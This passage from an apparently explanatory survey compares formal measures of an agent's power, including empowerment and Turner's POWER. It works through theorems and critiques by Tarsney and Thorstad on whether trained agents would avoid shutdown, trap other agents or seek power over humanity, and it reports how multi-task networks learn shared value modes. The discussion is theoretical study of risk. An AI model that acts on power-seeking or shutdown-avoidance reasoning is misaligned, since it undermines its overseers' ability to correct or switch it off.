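The robot reaches the floor it wants more often in the second lift, but has more empowerment in the first. POWER also ranks the second lift higher. If rewards on the two floors are independent and uniform, and the robot stays where it arrives, its POWER is 0.58 in the first lift and 0.60 in the second. Empowerment is higher in the first lift because the robot can reach floor B only if it pressed the faulty button, and that certainty adds more to empowerment than to the success rate. So the families can disagree even when every outcome is a goal,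 all goals count equally and the agent makes a single choice.

### Useless switches and swapped buttons

With more than one step, or goals that are not simply the outcomes, the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a human has three steps to enter one of four rooms, each a possible goal. There is also a board with seven switches unrelated to any goal. The robot must decide whether the doors or the switches will respond to the human.

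If the robot enables the switches, the human can flip any one of the seven at each step, or do nothing. These eight choices over three steps give 8³ = 512 different paths, so the human has 9 bits of empowerment. But every door is shut, so the human can attain none of the four goals, and goal revelation is zero. If the robot enables the doors, the human can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or wait throughout. That gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits, but the human can attain any of the four goals with certainty. An assistant that maximised the human's empowerment would enable the switches, and the difference in empowerment between the two options grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

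If we count only final states, the human can reach 64 settings of the board in three steps (6 bits), compared with 5 locations (2.32 bits), so counting paths does not explain the difference.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not compute POWER for this example. If the reward distribution picks one of the four rooms to reward, the human's POWER for γ near 1 is 0 with the switches and 1 with the doors. If instead every state has an independent uniform reward, including every setting of the switches, POWER favours the switches too. With enough time, the human can settle on any of 128 settings, which gives a POWER of 128/129, or 0.99. With the doors, there are only five places to settle, the four rooms and the hall, which gives 5/6, or 0.83. Whether the measures agree in this example therefore depends on whether the switches affect the reward. For a network trained on many tasks, that would depend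 on the tasks.

An example with swapped buttons shows that goal revelation does not determine success. A human has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the one they ask for 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it fails, and the failure gives no information about the goal, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the buttons are rewired so that asking for one goal delivers the other, an observer who knows the wiring still learns 0.9 bits. But the human now never succeeds, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

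This result depends on the human continuing to press the wrong button. Someone who learned the new wiring would press the other one and succeed 90 percent of the time again. The swap doesn't change empowerment, and it doesn't change attainable utility or POWER because both assume optimal behaviour. The switches are therefore a much stronger objection than the swapped wiring to treating the formal measures as one quantity. The wiring matters for agents with fixed habits, which may well include a trained network in an unfamiliar environment.

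An agent can also attain every goal with zero empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' floor requires that no path satisfies two goals, and everyday errands often break this condition. Suppose a conveyor belt carries the office robot past all hundred delivery points, and the robot completes each errand as it passes. Its individual power is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, but its empowerment is zero because only one path is possible.

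For such cases, they prove a different floor, which compares how often the agent satisfies the goal it pursues with how often its path would satisfy a goal picked at random. If there are two rounds, each completing fifty of the hundred errands, the robot can always choose the round that includes its own errand. It succeeds 100 percent of the time, while its path would complete a randomly picked errand 50 percent of the time, so the floor is 1 bit. The robot's actual empowerment is also 1 bit if it can choose only between the two rounds. On the conveyor belt, both rates are 100 percent, so the floor is zero.

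This matters for the argument about trained networks, which starts from conditions that help with many goals. The more goals a single course of action serves, the less the agent needs to be able to choose between courses to achieve them. An agent can then have high average attainable utility but little control, and the proof that links average attainable utility to empowerment no longer applies.

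### How often the scores agree on random states

The counterexamples show that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore ran a simulation on 50,000 random states, with 50 states in each of 1,000 environments. In every state, the agent chooses once among eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome is also a possible goal, and the agent always picks the action most likely to achieve its goal.

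The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as it must if the theorem and the code are correct. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average goal revelation 0.497 bits and the average floor 0.274 bits. Kendall's τ was used to compare how the scores rank the states of an environment. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Scores compared | Average rank correlation (τ) | Environments with the same best state |
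|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | not reported |

The comparison of empowerment with the floor is the most useful here because it also shows how far empowerment agrees with one version of POWER. In this simulation the floor always rises with individual power, and individual power rises with POWER for a reward on one randomly chosen outcome. Empowerment therefore has the same rank correlation, 0.581, with that version of POWER as with the floor. Empowerment and that version of POWER put about 79 percent of pairs of states in the same order and the other 21 percent in opposite orders.

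Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement on the best state to a coin flip, which somewhat understates it, because two unrelated scores would rank the same one of 50 states first only 2 percent of the time. When the scores had different best states, the best state on one still tended to rank high on the other. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than 96 percent of states, and the state with the most goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. An agent that pursued one of these scores would usually do well on the next one in the chain.

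But the set-up favours agreement, as they point out. Every outcome is a goal, so it has nothing like the useless switches, and the agent's actions are never wired to the wrong goal. Introducing either problem can reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The set-up also has only one step, which rules out disagreements about time, such as those over the two branches of the fork or over the junction and the halls.

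In another respect the test is harsh, because the scores have to rank states that don't differ much. All the states come from the same random process, so none is a dead end and none is a hub from which the agent can reliably get anywhere. If each action had only one possible outcome, empowerment and individual power would both equal the logarithm of the number of outcomes within reach, and would agree perfectly. Consistent with this, the correlation between goal revelation and the floor rose from about 0.62 to 0.72 when the program drew more predictable actions.

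The measures agreed less in larger environments. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Over the same range, the correlation between goal revelation and the floor fell from 0.693 to 0.556. Even the largest of these environments is tiny, and the simulation doesn't show whether the decline continues.

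The simulation also measured how often different goals lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals lead the agent to behave in only two ways, its path can reveal at most 1 bit about them. In a third of the random states, at least two of the five goals had the same best action. Goal revelation fell 1.825 bits short of its maximum, but shared behaviour accounted for only 0.138 bits of that, and chance in the outcomes accounted for the rest. However, the simulation used random outcome probabilities, so it had no chargers or doors that would make the same action best for different goals.

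### Whether counting whole paths repairs empowerment

Turner and colleagues find that empowerment oscillates with the horizon and does not account for intermediate choices, and they use both flaws as arguments for POWER. Turner repeats the comparison in his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

Simple examples show how the suggested repair, measuring control over whole paths, would work. For the oscillation, suppose the robot starts in a hall with two side rooms and must return to the hall after each visit. Measured by control over the final state, its empowerment is 1 bit for odd horizons and 0 bits for even ones. But the number of possible paths never falls and doubles with every visit, so empowerment measured over paths grows by 1 bit every two steps, and its average per step approaches half a bit.

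Empowerment over final states can miss control that POWER counts. Suppose a robot passes through corridor A or B and ends in room A or B. In one building each corridor leads only to the room with the same letter, and in another both corridors lead to both rooms. Empowerment over final states is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon. If corridor A and room B each carry a reward, the robot can collect both only in the second building. Turner and colleagues prove for a case of this kind that the state with independent choices has more POWER whenever rewards are independent and identically distributed and γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Counting paths gives the same order, with 1 bit in the first building and 2 bits in the second.

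As on the fork, the repair comes from counting paths, not from feedback. But counting paths also creates a new conflict with POWER. The table compares the hall and two states from the fork with a lobby, where the robot must immediately enter one of a hundred rooms and stay there. All values follow from the definitions, and none of the papers reports this comparison. The horizon is eight steps, and POWER uses independent uniform rewards and γ near 1.

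| State | Final state | Any path | Paths from fixed rules | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby with 100 rooms | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.99 |
| R1 | 1 bit | 8 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.67 |
| L1 | 1 bit | 5.78 bits | 1 bit | 0.58 |
| Hall with two side rooms | 0 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0.58 |

Over eight steps, an agent at R1 has more empowerment by paths than an agent in the lobby, which can choose among a hundred rooms, because there are 256 different paths through R1 and R2. Hardly any of these paths are useful, since an optimal agent settles in the better of the two states. Each further step adds another bit at R1 and nothing in the lobby, so a longer horizon widens the gap. Empowerment over final states already ranked the lobby above R1, which is the right order.

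Salge and colleagues had warned that if an agent can sense every action it has taken, then every sequence of actions has a distinct result, and empowerment becomes the same everywhere. Recording the whole path partly creates this problem, although the path doesn't show actions that have no effect on the state.

Turner and colleagues suggest counting only the paths produced by *stationary* policies, which always take the same action in the same state. R1 has three such paths: stay, move to R2 and stay there, or alternate between the two. L1 and the hall have two each. This count ranks the four states in the same order as POWER, including the tie between L1 and the hall. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version lets the agent take its whole history into account, so it also counts paths where the agent acts differently when it returns to a state.

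Even the restricted count would not agree with POWER in general. On the board of seven switches, fixed rules can take the agent through the settings in thousands of different orders. The order hardly affects POWER if the agent is patient and rewards depend only on the current setting, because nearly all of the agent's reward then comes from the setting where it stops.

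## How strongly different rewards favour the same states

The middle claim in the argument about trained networks is that most task rewards favour states with many options. Theorems support this claim, but a bare majority, or even a tie, can satisfy their technical definition of "most". So it matters how large the majority is, and how strongly each reward function favours or disfavours those states.

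### Swapping rewards between states

On the fork, the left branch leads to L1 and L2, and the right branch leads to R1 and R2. Suppose a reward function gives 1 per step in L1 and L2 and nothing elsewhere. The agent should then go left. If we swap the rewards of L1 and R1, and those of L2 and R2, it should go right. The same swap turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right, because the agent can do on the right everything it can do on the left.

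The reverse doesn't always hold. Suppose R2 has a reward of 1, L2 has 0.7 and the other two have nothing. A patient agent goes right and settles in R2. After the swap, L2 has the reward of 1 and R2 has 0.7, but the agent can spend only half its steps in L2, so it still goes right.

Turner and colleagues build their theorems on this asymmetry. A *permutation* of a reward function assigns the same numbers to the states in a different order. Choice A contains a *copy* of choice B's options if swapping some pairs of states turns everything the agent can do after B into something it can do after A. Each permutation that favours B then has its own partner, shared with no other, that favours A. So at least as many permutations of any reward function favour A, which has the larger set of options, as favour B. The same holds for reward distributions, and for comparisons of POWER as well as of optimal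 actions.

The theorem's "at least as many" allows many ties. Suppose a robot must choose between a dead end and a hub with 99 rooms, where it picks one room and stays. One of these hundred states has a reward of 0 and the others have 1. The hub is strictly better only if the dead end has the 0, which happens in one permutation in a hundred. In the rest, a patient robot has no reason to prefer either. The theorem still holds, since no permutation makes the dead end better.

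Turner and colleagues also warn that most rewards can agree with each pairwise comparison in a ranking of states even when most don't agree with the whole ranking. Suppose three buildings have three rooms, two rooms and one room, every room has an independent uniform reward, and each building is judged by its best room. In any pair, the larger building is better under 60 to 75 percent of rewards, but only a third of rewards rank all three buildings by size. If a network learned that ranking as a single scale of how good the buildings are, the scale would put at least two buildings in the wrong order for the other two thirds of rewards.

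Counting every permutation once assumes that all are equally likely, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some than others. For example, designers often give no reward after shutdown. If the 99 rooms have rewards between 0 and 1 and shutdown always has 0, every reward function favours staying on. If each step in a room is instead penalised for the energy it uses, so that the rewards lie between −1 and 0, every reward function favours shutdown. The theorem holds in both cases only because it also counts permutations that a designer might never write, in which shutdown has some other reward and one of the rooms has the 0.

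The theorems have conditions on the environment too. For most discount rates, the copy has to match the original step by step, which Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. The condition is easier to satisfy for an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, because only the states or cycles where it can end up matter. For any one state where such an agent could stay forever, most rewards make it optimal to end up somewhere else, provided it has other places to stay. This applies to a particular spot on the office floor as well as to shutdown. But a robot can pass through that spot on its way elsewhere, whereas it can't leave shutdown, so for most rewards it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

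Their example is the video game Pac-Man. In one position, moving left runs into a ghost and ends the game, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's configurations, an agent that maximises its average reward therefore does not go left. Hardly any of these assignments resemble the game's actual score.

### How large the majority is

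The majority of rewards that favour the hub grows with the number of rooms it offers. Suppose it offers k rooms, and the rewards of the rooms and the dead end are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of these k + 1 rewards is equally likely to be in any of the k + 1 places, so the hub is the better choice with probability k/(k + 1). The rewards don't have to be uniform, because among the permutations of any k + 1 different numbers, exactly k out of k + 1 put the largest in one of the hub's rooms.

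Turner and colleagues ask whether an environment with a million suitable swaps must have stronger incentives than one with a single swap. In this example, more swaps do mean a larger majority. The dead end can trade rewards with any of the k rooms, so every permutation that favours the dead end corresponds to k permutations that favour the hub.

A majority of rewards could still differ widely in how much they favour the hub. Let D be the value of the hub minus the value of the dead end for one reward function, measured as reward per step for a patient agent. The mean squared difference then has two parts:

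E[D²] = (E[D])² + Var(D)

The first part comes from the average advantage, which is the same for every reward. The second comes from how the advantage varies between rewards. For k = 2, the average advantage is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, so the first part is 1/36. The second part, the variance, is 5/36. The average advantage therefore accounts for only a sixth of the mean squared difference, although two thirds of rewards favour the hub.

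The table gives the corresponding figures for other choices, assuming that the two sets of rooms don't overlap. The figures follow from the uniform distribution and do not appear in any of the papers.

| Choice | Rewards that favour the larger set | Average advantage | Share of mean squared difference due to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms or a dead end | 67% | 0.17 | 17% |
| 9 rooms or a dead end | 90% | 0.40 | 64% |
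| 99 rooms or a dead end | 99% | 0.49 | 74% |
| 3 rooms or 2 rooms | 60% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 100 rooms or 50 rooms | 67% | 0.01 | 17% |
| 100 rooms or 99 rooms | 50.3% | 0.0001 | 0.005% |

The share of rewards that favour the larger hub depends on the ratio of the two room counts, so a hub with twice as many rooms as another is better for two thirds of rewards, whatever its size. The average advantage shrinks as both hubs grow, because the best of fifty random rewards is already close to 1. The shared preference is therefore weak between similar sets of options and strong between staying on and shutting down. For the office robot, reaching the charger before the battery dies is like the third row, while choosing between two corridors with roughly the same number of doors is closer to the last.

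The share in the last column never exceeds 75 percent, even with unlimited rooms. The hub is then worth 1 for every reward, and the remaining variation comes from the dead end's own random reward. If the convention were that shutdown always gets a reward of 0, the share would be 89 percent with two rooms and more than 99.9 percent with 99, so this choice affects the share more than dozens of extra rooms do.

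### When most rewards bypass the state with more POWER

The sets of rooms in these examples were separate. In the earlier example of the junction and the corridor, the rooms overlap, and the junction has more POWER (3/4 versus 2/3) even though going there is optimal for only a third of rewards. The theorem about optimal actions doesn't apply there because it requires that the agent can reach the rooms on each side only by choosing that side.

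Going to the junction is better on average but worse for most rewards, because the gains are larger than the losses. When the room that only the junction serves is the best, going there gains 1/4 on average. When one of the other two is best, the detour delays the robot slightly, which hardly matters if γ is close to 1. Averaged over all rewards, the gain is about 1/12. Turner and colleagues describe this as a contrast between mean and median optimal value, and they use the example to show that the definition of POWER does not by itself make seeking it optimal.

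If the robot has to set off before it learns its errand, it should go to the junction, but if it already knows the errand, it should take the corridor two times out of three. POWER is the value of a position to an agent that will learn its reward only after arriving, whereas in much of multi-task training the network receives the task at the start.

Turner and colleagues show that this conflict disappears for an agent that maximises its average reward when it must choose between separate regions and can't come back. If one region contains a copy of the places where the agent could end up in the other, then for most reward distributions the first region has at least as much POWER, and going there tends to be optimal. They expect such choices to be fairly common in environments with irreversible actions.

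### POWER in a maze at short and long horizons

The discount rate γ can reverse which state most rewards favour. For example, the robot can enter any of three rooms in one step from a lobby, but from a corridor it must first spend a step in a hall that leads to nine rooms. With independent uniform rewards, the lobby has a POWER of 3/4 at every γ. The corridor's POWER is (1 − γ)/2 + 9γ/10, which is larger than the lobby's only when γ exceeds 0.625. Three quarters of rewards give more future value at the lobby when γ is close to 0, and three quarters give more at the corridor when γ is close to 1.

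Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, found a similar shift when he computed POWER on grids for a series of LessWrong posts. He drew an independent uniform reward for every cell, solved for the optimal policy and averaged the results over many draws. In a maze of 31 cells with γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at the junctions, lower in the corridors and lowest in the dead ends. All the junctions scored about the same because an agent this short-sighted considers little beyond its next step.

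With γ = 0.99, the highest values moved to a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. The far-sighted agent has more POWER at the junction within seven steps of every cell than at the one at least ten steps from the far corner. He reports the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells and concludes that instrumental value concentrates in fewer states as the horizon grows.

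The ranking alone gives little indication of how much an agent loses by being in a lower-ranked state. If the agent can step back from every move, as in an ordinary maze, the bound that Turner and colleagues prove for reversible moves limits the difference between neighbouring cells to 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.01, so even cells ten steps apart differ by at most 0.1, and a far-sighted agent loses little by being in the wrong one. Harris resets the colour scale of his animation for each discount rate, so small differences can look as striking as large ones.

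The agent goes to the cell with the best reward and passes through central cells only if they are on the way. In a comment on the post, Harris suggests that an agent with a single fixed goal would first gain POWER and then use it up, and could finish with none. He calls this hypothetical and proposes to test it by plotting POWER along agents' paths. If he is right, agents with different goals could favour the same states early on but different ones by the end, and an agent that preferred POWER at every step would not finish its task.

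Harris also put a second agent in the maze. The first agent learned its optimal policies alone, and the second then found its best responses to those fixed policies. Each agent's rewards were random and independent of the other's. Across the 961 joint positions, the two agents' POWER was negatively correlated. When Harris forbade the agents to share a cell, the far-sighted second agent had the most POWER where it could soon trap the first in a dead-end corridor. He saw no sign of this at lower values of the discount rate γ, and it appeared rather abruptly as he raised γ.

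Harris takes the series' results as direct experimental evidence that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete. However, he gave each joint position its own random reward, so whenever one agent moves, the other faces a new set of rewards throughout the maze. This builds in some interference that ordinary tasks don't have, because the value of delivering a parcel rarely depends on where someone else is standing. He also says his conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

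### Which comparisons hold for every distribution of goals

The maze calculations used one reward distribution. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we can predict about an agent's choices when we know almost nothing about its goals. His agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and they care only about the final outcome. Each position in the tree gives an agent a set of available *lotteries*, each assigning a probability to every outcome. More power means a larger set, in one of several senses of "larger".

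The agent's utilities come from an unknown probability distribution. Tarsney assumes only that the distribution treats all outcomes alike, allows every pattern of utilities, and almost never produces an agent indifferent to everything. He counts a ranking of positions as a convergent instrumental goal in the strict sense if, for every such distribution, the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions.

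The simplest sense of "larger" is inclusion, where one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more. Then no agent does worse at the first position and some do better, so the ranking is convergent. If the first position extends the possibilities of the second in every direction, every agent except those indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers it, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

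Inclusion is rare in practice, since most choices close off something. Tarsney therefore also allows outcomes to be swapped, much as Turner and colleagues do with states, but this weakens the prediction. In his counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these is a copy of going up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, so going down offers that copy plus an extra lottery. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, every agent with the opposite preference goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down without it. Most agents do favour the larger set if it surrounds the copy on all sides.

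Tarsney proves that no ranking of this kind can cover every pair of positions. In the proof, an agent facing ten possible outcomes can either rule out one and make the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/4 and leave the others at 1/12 each.

An agent that is easy to please values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. It gets an expected utility of 1 if it eliminates the bad outcome and 11/12 if it promotes a good one, so it eliminates. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/4 if it promotes the good outcome and 1/9 if it eliminates a bad one, so it promotes. A distribution that produces almost only easy-to-please agents and one that produces almost only hard-to-please agents both meet Tarsney's conditions, so neither position can rank higher for all distributions that meet them.

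POWER ranks every pair of states, but only after the researcher chooses a reward distribution. With independent uniform utilities, for example, the average optimal value is 0.57 for promoting one outcome and 0.55 for eliminating one. With mostly easy-to-please agents, the order reverses. So no single average over rewards is worth pursuing whatever the tasks are, even if the tasks have no bias towards particular outcomes.

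Tarsney argues that the theory predicts more when an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent in that position would have nearly every option that any other position offers, so comparing different kinds of power is mostly no longer a problem. He expects the theory to predict much less in a world with many competing agents, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything like this and trying is risky.

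He leaves open how often an agent would seek power when success is uncertain. Suppose each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent can either choose freely among m outcomes or take a gamble, which gives it a free choice among a vast number of outcomes with probability p and a utility of 0 otherwise. Success is worth almost 1, so the agent gambles if the best of its m outcomes is worth less than p, which has probability pᵐ. At p = 0.9, the agent gambles for 90 percent of utility functions if it has one available outcome, 59 percent if it has five, and 12 percent if it has twenty.

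These numbers also depend on the distribution of utility functions. Suppose only one outcome in a thousand is worth anything to the agent, and it can already choose among twenty. For 98 percent of such utility functions, the outcome it wants is out of reach, so it would gamble at any odds. If instead all outcomes but one were worth 1, it would never gamble, because it could already get an outcome worth 1. Near-absolute power is attractive under nearly all utility functions only if the agent can get it without giving up much, or is hard to satisfy with what it has.

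### The objection that the theorems prove too little

Thorstad's main objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is that these theorems don't establish the danger people cite them for. Arguments about catastrophic risk depend on the claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. That doesn't follow from the claim that power would help with many goals, or even from the claim that agents would seek some power. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

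In his view, Turner and colleagues at most support the claim that agents avoid shutdown and preserve options. Showing that agents would also take control away from people requires further argument. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent that seeks POWER becomes better able to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or to save the whales.

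Thorstad also tries to use the counting argument against itself. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most permutations favour going there. The counting argument then implies that telling an agent about Dreamland would make it safe. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all the sheep about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

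Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and counting the ways to permute them doesn't show how easily it could have had others. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, so most permutations of a decent person's values would favour some crime. That doesn't mean decent people are lucky not to be criminals, because upbringing doesn't produce values at random, and Thorstad argues that training doesn't either.

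The best reply avoids counting where it can. Tarsney, responding to *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the argument, treats survival as a case of inclusion. An agent that stays on can still do nothing, and so can bring about roughly what would have happened if it had been shut down. Staying on is then at least as good for every goal, and showing this doesn't require swapping outcomes. The same reasoning covers Dreamland if the agent can still enter it later. It doesn't cover Thorstad's own version, in which an agent that enters one of the rooms can't go back. It also assumes that the agent loses nothing by staying on, which may be false if people are trying to switch it off.

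Tarsney answers the complaint that "most" may mean barely more than half by saying that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a fair answer about the size of the probability, but the probability still comes from treating the agent's goals as random, which is the assumption Thorstad rejects. Thorstad's objection stands on this point, because Tarsney himself says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random.

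This objection is weaker against the narrower claim about networks trained on many tasks. Developers choose those tasks, so we can examine the actual rewards instead of considering every permutation of them. For example, the list of errands and the size of the battery determine whether stopping at the charger helps with ninety of the robot's hundred errands or only ten.

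## What a network learns when trained on many rewards

Suppose ninety of the hundred errands go better with a full battery and unlocked doors. A network trained on all hundred could learn one estimate of how useful a situation is and apply it to every errand, or it could learn a hundred separate estimates that happen to overlap. For simple networks, learning theory predicts which patterns in the training targets the network learns first, and which it keeps if it lacks room for all of them.

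### Why strong patterns come first

The clearest results concern deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how training proceeds in such a network with one hidden layer. To apply their result to the office robot, suppose the network takes the robot's state as input and has a hundred outputs, each estimating the state's value for one errand. The correct values form a table with a row for each errand and a column for each state.

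Any such table is a sum of *modes*. A mode consists of a pattern across states, such as "high near the charger, low far away", and a list of how much each errand uses that pattern and in which direction. The *singular value* s of a mode is its strength in the table, and s² is proportional to the share of the table's variation that the mode accounts for. During training, the strength u of the mode in the network's own output follows

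τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The factor s − u is the error that remains. The factor u appears because the weights in each layer change in proportion to the weights in the other, so a mode that is weak in both layers grows slowly at first. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. From a small starting value ε, this takes a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so a mode with twice the singular value needs roughly half the time.

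This head start comes from the hidden layer. Without a hidden layer, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode would cover the same fraction of the distance to its final value in the same time. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that hidden layers do not let a linear network compute anything new, but they drastically change how it trains.

The solution assumes squared error, fixed targets, a small learning rate, and small starting weights arranged so that the modes don't interfere. It also assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal size, which holds if every state has its own input unit and occurs equally often. In simulations that started from small random weights, linear networks followed the predicted curves closely. So did a nonlinear network that learned 1,000 features for each of 32 inputs, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this match probably depends on the problem.

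*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) reports the same order in ordinary training, including in nonlinear deep networks, but not in meta-learners, which are networks trained to pick up new tasks from experience. A robot that had to work out its errand from the rewards it received would be a meta-learner.

### A shared mode can be early and small

The theory lets us calculate how a network would treat a pattern that all tasks share. The calculation below is not from any of the papers. Suppose there are T tasks, the values for each are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 across states, and the values for any two tasks have correlation ρ. The correlation matrix then has one large eigenvalue, 1 + (T − 1)ρ, for the shared mode, which all tasks use equally and in the same direction. The other T − 1 eigenvalues are all 1 − ρ, and the eigenvalues add up to T.

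With a hundred tasks and a correlation of only 0.05, the shared mode has an eigenvalue of 5.95 and each of the others has 0.95. The shared mode therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the variance. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, and √(5.95/0.95) is 2.5, so the network learns the shared mode about 2.5 times sooner than the rest. (The logarithm in the learning time reduces this to about 2.3 if every mode starts at a millionth of its typical final strength.)

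Adding tasks increases the head start but not the share:

| Tasks, with ρ = 0.05 | Variance due to the shared mode | Head start over other modes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 1.2 times sooner |
| 100 | 6.0% | 2.5 times sooner |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 7 times sooner |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 23 times sooner |

These figures require more states than tasks, because otherwise the table cannot have that many separate modes. With ten thousand tasks, the network would learn the shared mode long before anything else, but that mode would explain only 5 percent of the variance.

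So a network can learn a mode first without that mode ever dominating its behaviour. While the network has learned only the shared mode, its hundred estimates rank the states identically, and a robot that acted on them would seek the same states on every errand. In the linear model, this phase ends when the network learns the other modes. From then on, the robot values the charger on the parcel errand only as much as charging helps with parcels.

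Limited capacity could make the phase permanent. Saxe and colleagues show that a network with fewer hidden units than modes learns only the strongest modes, one per unit. With ten hidden units and a hundred tasks, it would learn the shared mode and nine others. Together these cover 14.5 percent of the variance, and the shared mode makes up 41 percent of what the network has learned. With fifty hidden units, the shared mode makes up only 11 percent of what it has learned.

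Assuming that all errands are equally correlated also exaggerates the shared mode's advantage. Suppose ten of the errands are deliveries to the third floor, and their values have a correlation of 0.9 with one another. That group alone has a mode with an eigenvalue of at least 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1. The network would learn "close to the third floor" before it learned what all hundred errands have in common.

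### What the tasks have in common

The calculation does not determine what the shared mode represents. Whether the mode is related to options depends first on whose behaviour the values describe.

If the robot follows one fixed policy whatever its errand, the value of a state is linear in the reward. Doubling the reward doubles the value, and adding two rewards adds their values, so the average value over many rewards is the value of the average reward. When the rewards of all states are independent and have the same distribution, say with a mean of 1/2, the average reward is 1/2 everywhere. At γ = 0.9, the average value is then 5 in every state, including a dead end and a lobby with a hundred rooms.

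Optimal value is not linear in the reward function. Suppose one reward function gives 1 in room A and another gives 1 in room B. A robot that can choose its room gets 1 under either function. It also gets only 1 under their sum, because it can't be in both rooms at once. Options raise average optimal value only because the robot chooses differently for different reward functions.

For example, a campus might have a great many separate buildings, half with one room and half with two. Each errand gives every room an independent uniform reward between 0 and 1, and the robot settles in one room of the building it is in. If it picks the room at random, both kinds of building are worth 1/2 on average, and the values for any two errands are uncorrelated across buildings. If it picks the best room, one-room buildings are still worth 1/2 on average but two-room buildings are worth 2/3, and the correlation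 is 1/11. With a hundred errands, the shared mode then has an eigenvalue of 10 and accounts for 10 percent of the variance, and the network learns it 3.3 times faster than the other modes.

The pattern in this shared mode is the number of rooms, which is what a measure of options should detect. The mode can also account for much of the variance. If the two-room buildings had nine rooms instead, the correlation would be 0.47 and the mode's share would be 47 percent. The argument that networks learn to value options is strongest in environments like this, where some states offer far more options than others and are otherwise unrelated.

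The result is different when places are connected to each other. One example is a long corridor where each errand has a single goal, equally likely to be at any spot, and γ is so close to 1 that value falls in proportion to distance. Averaged over errands, value is highest in the middle, for the same reason that far-sighted agents in Harris's maze had the most POWER near the centre. But after each errand's average value is subtracted, this shared preference accounts for only a ninth of the remaining variance.

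The strongest mode in the corridor distinguishes the two ends and accounts for 82 percent. Errands at opposite ends use it in opposite directions. A linear network would learn it in less than half the time it needs for any mode that treats the two ends alike. Many errands use this mode, so the network can learn it once instead of separately for each errand. Like a map, the mode helps the robot find its goals, but it gives the robot no reason to prefer any one place on all errands.

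### What random rewards did to the features of trained networks

Researchers have studied networks that learn many random rewards at once, mostly to improve performance on a main task. The extra predictions are called *auxiliary tasks*. Researchers ask which *features* these tasks produce, where features are the numbers in the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its outputs. The theory uses the *successor representation*, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state from each starting state, with later visits discounted. For a fixed policy, multiplying this table by a reward function gives the value of each state.

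Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analysed a network with K features and a very large number of outputs, each predicting the value of a different random reward under the same policy. They held the output weights fixed at random values, so training changed only the features. The features converge to random mixtures in which the leading singular vectors of the successor representation have the most weight. Those singular vectors are also the best features for predicting the value of an unknown reward, if the rewards in different states are independent and normally distributed. If the network instead makes many predictions of one reward that is always zero, the features shrink towards zero.

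The leading vectors form a map much like the corridor's. If the policy is as likely to step from one state to another as to step back, the first vector has the same value in every state. The next ones vary slowly across the environment, for example from one wing of a building to the other. None of them marks states with many options as better, because a vector's weight can be positive for one reward and negative for another.

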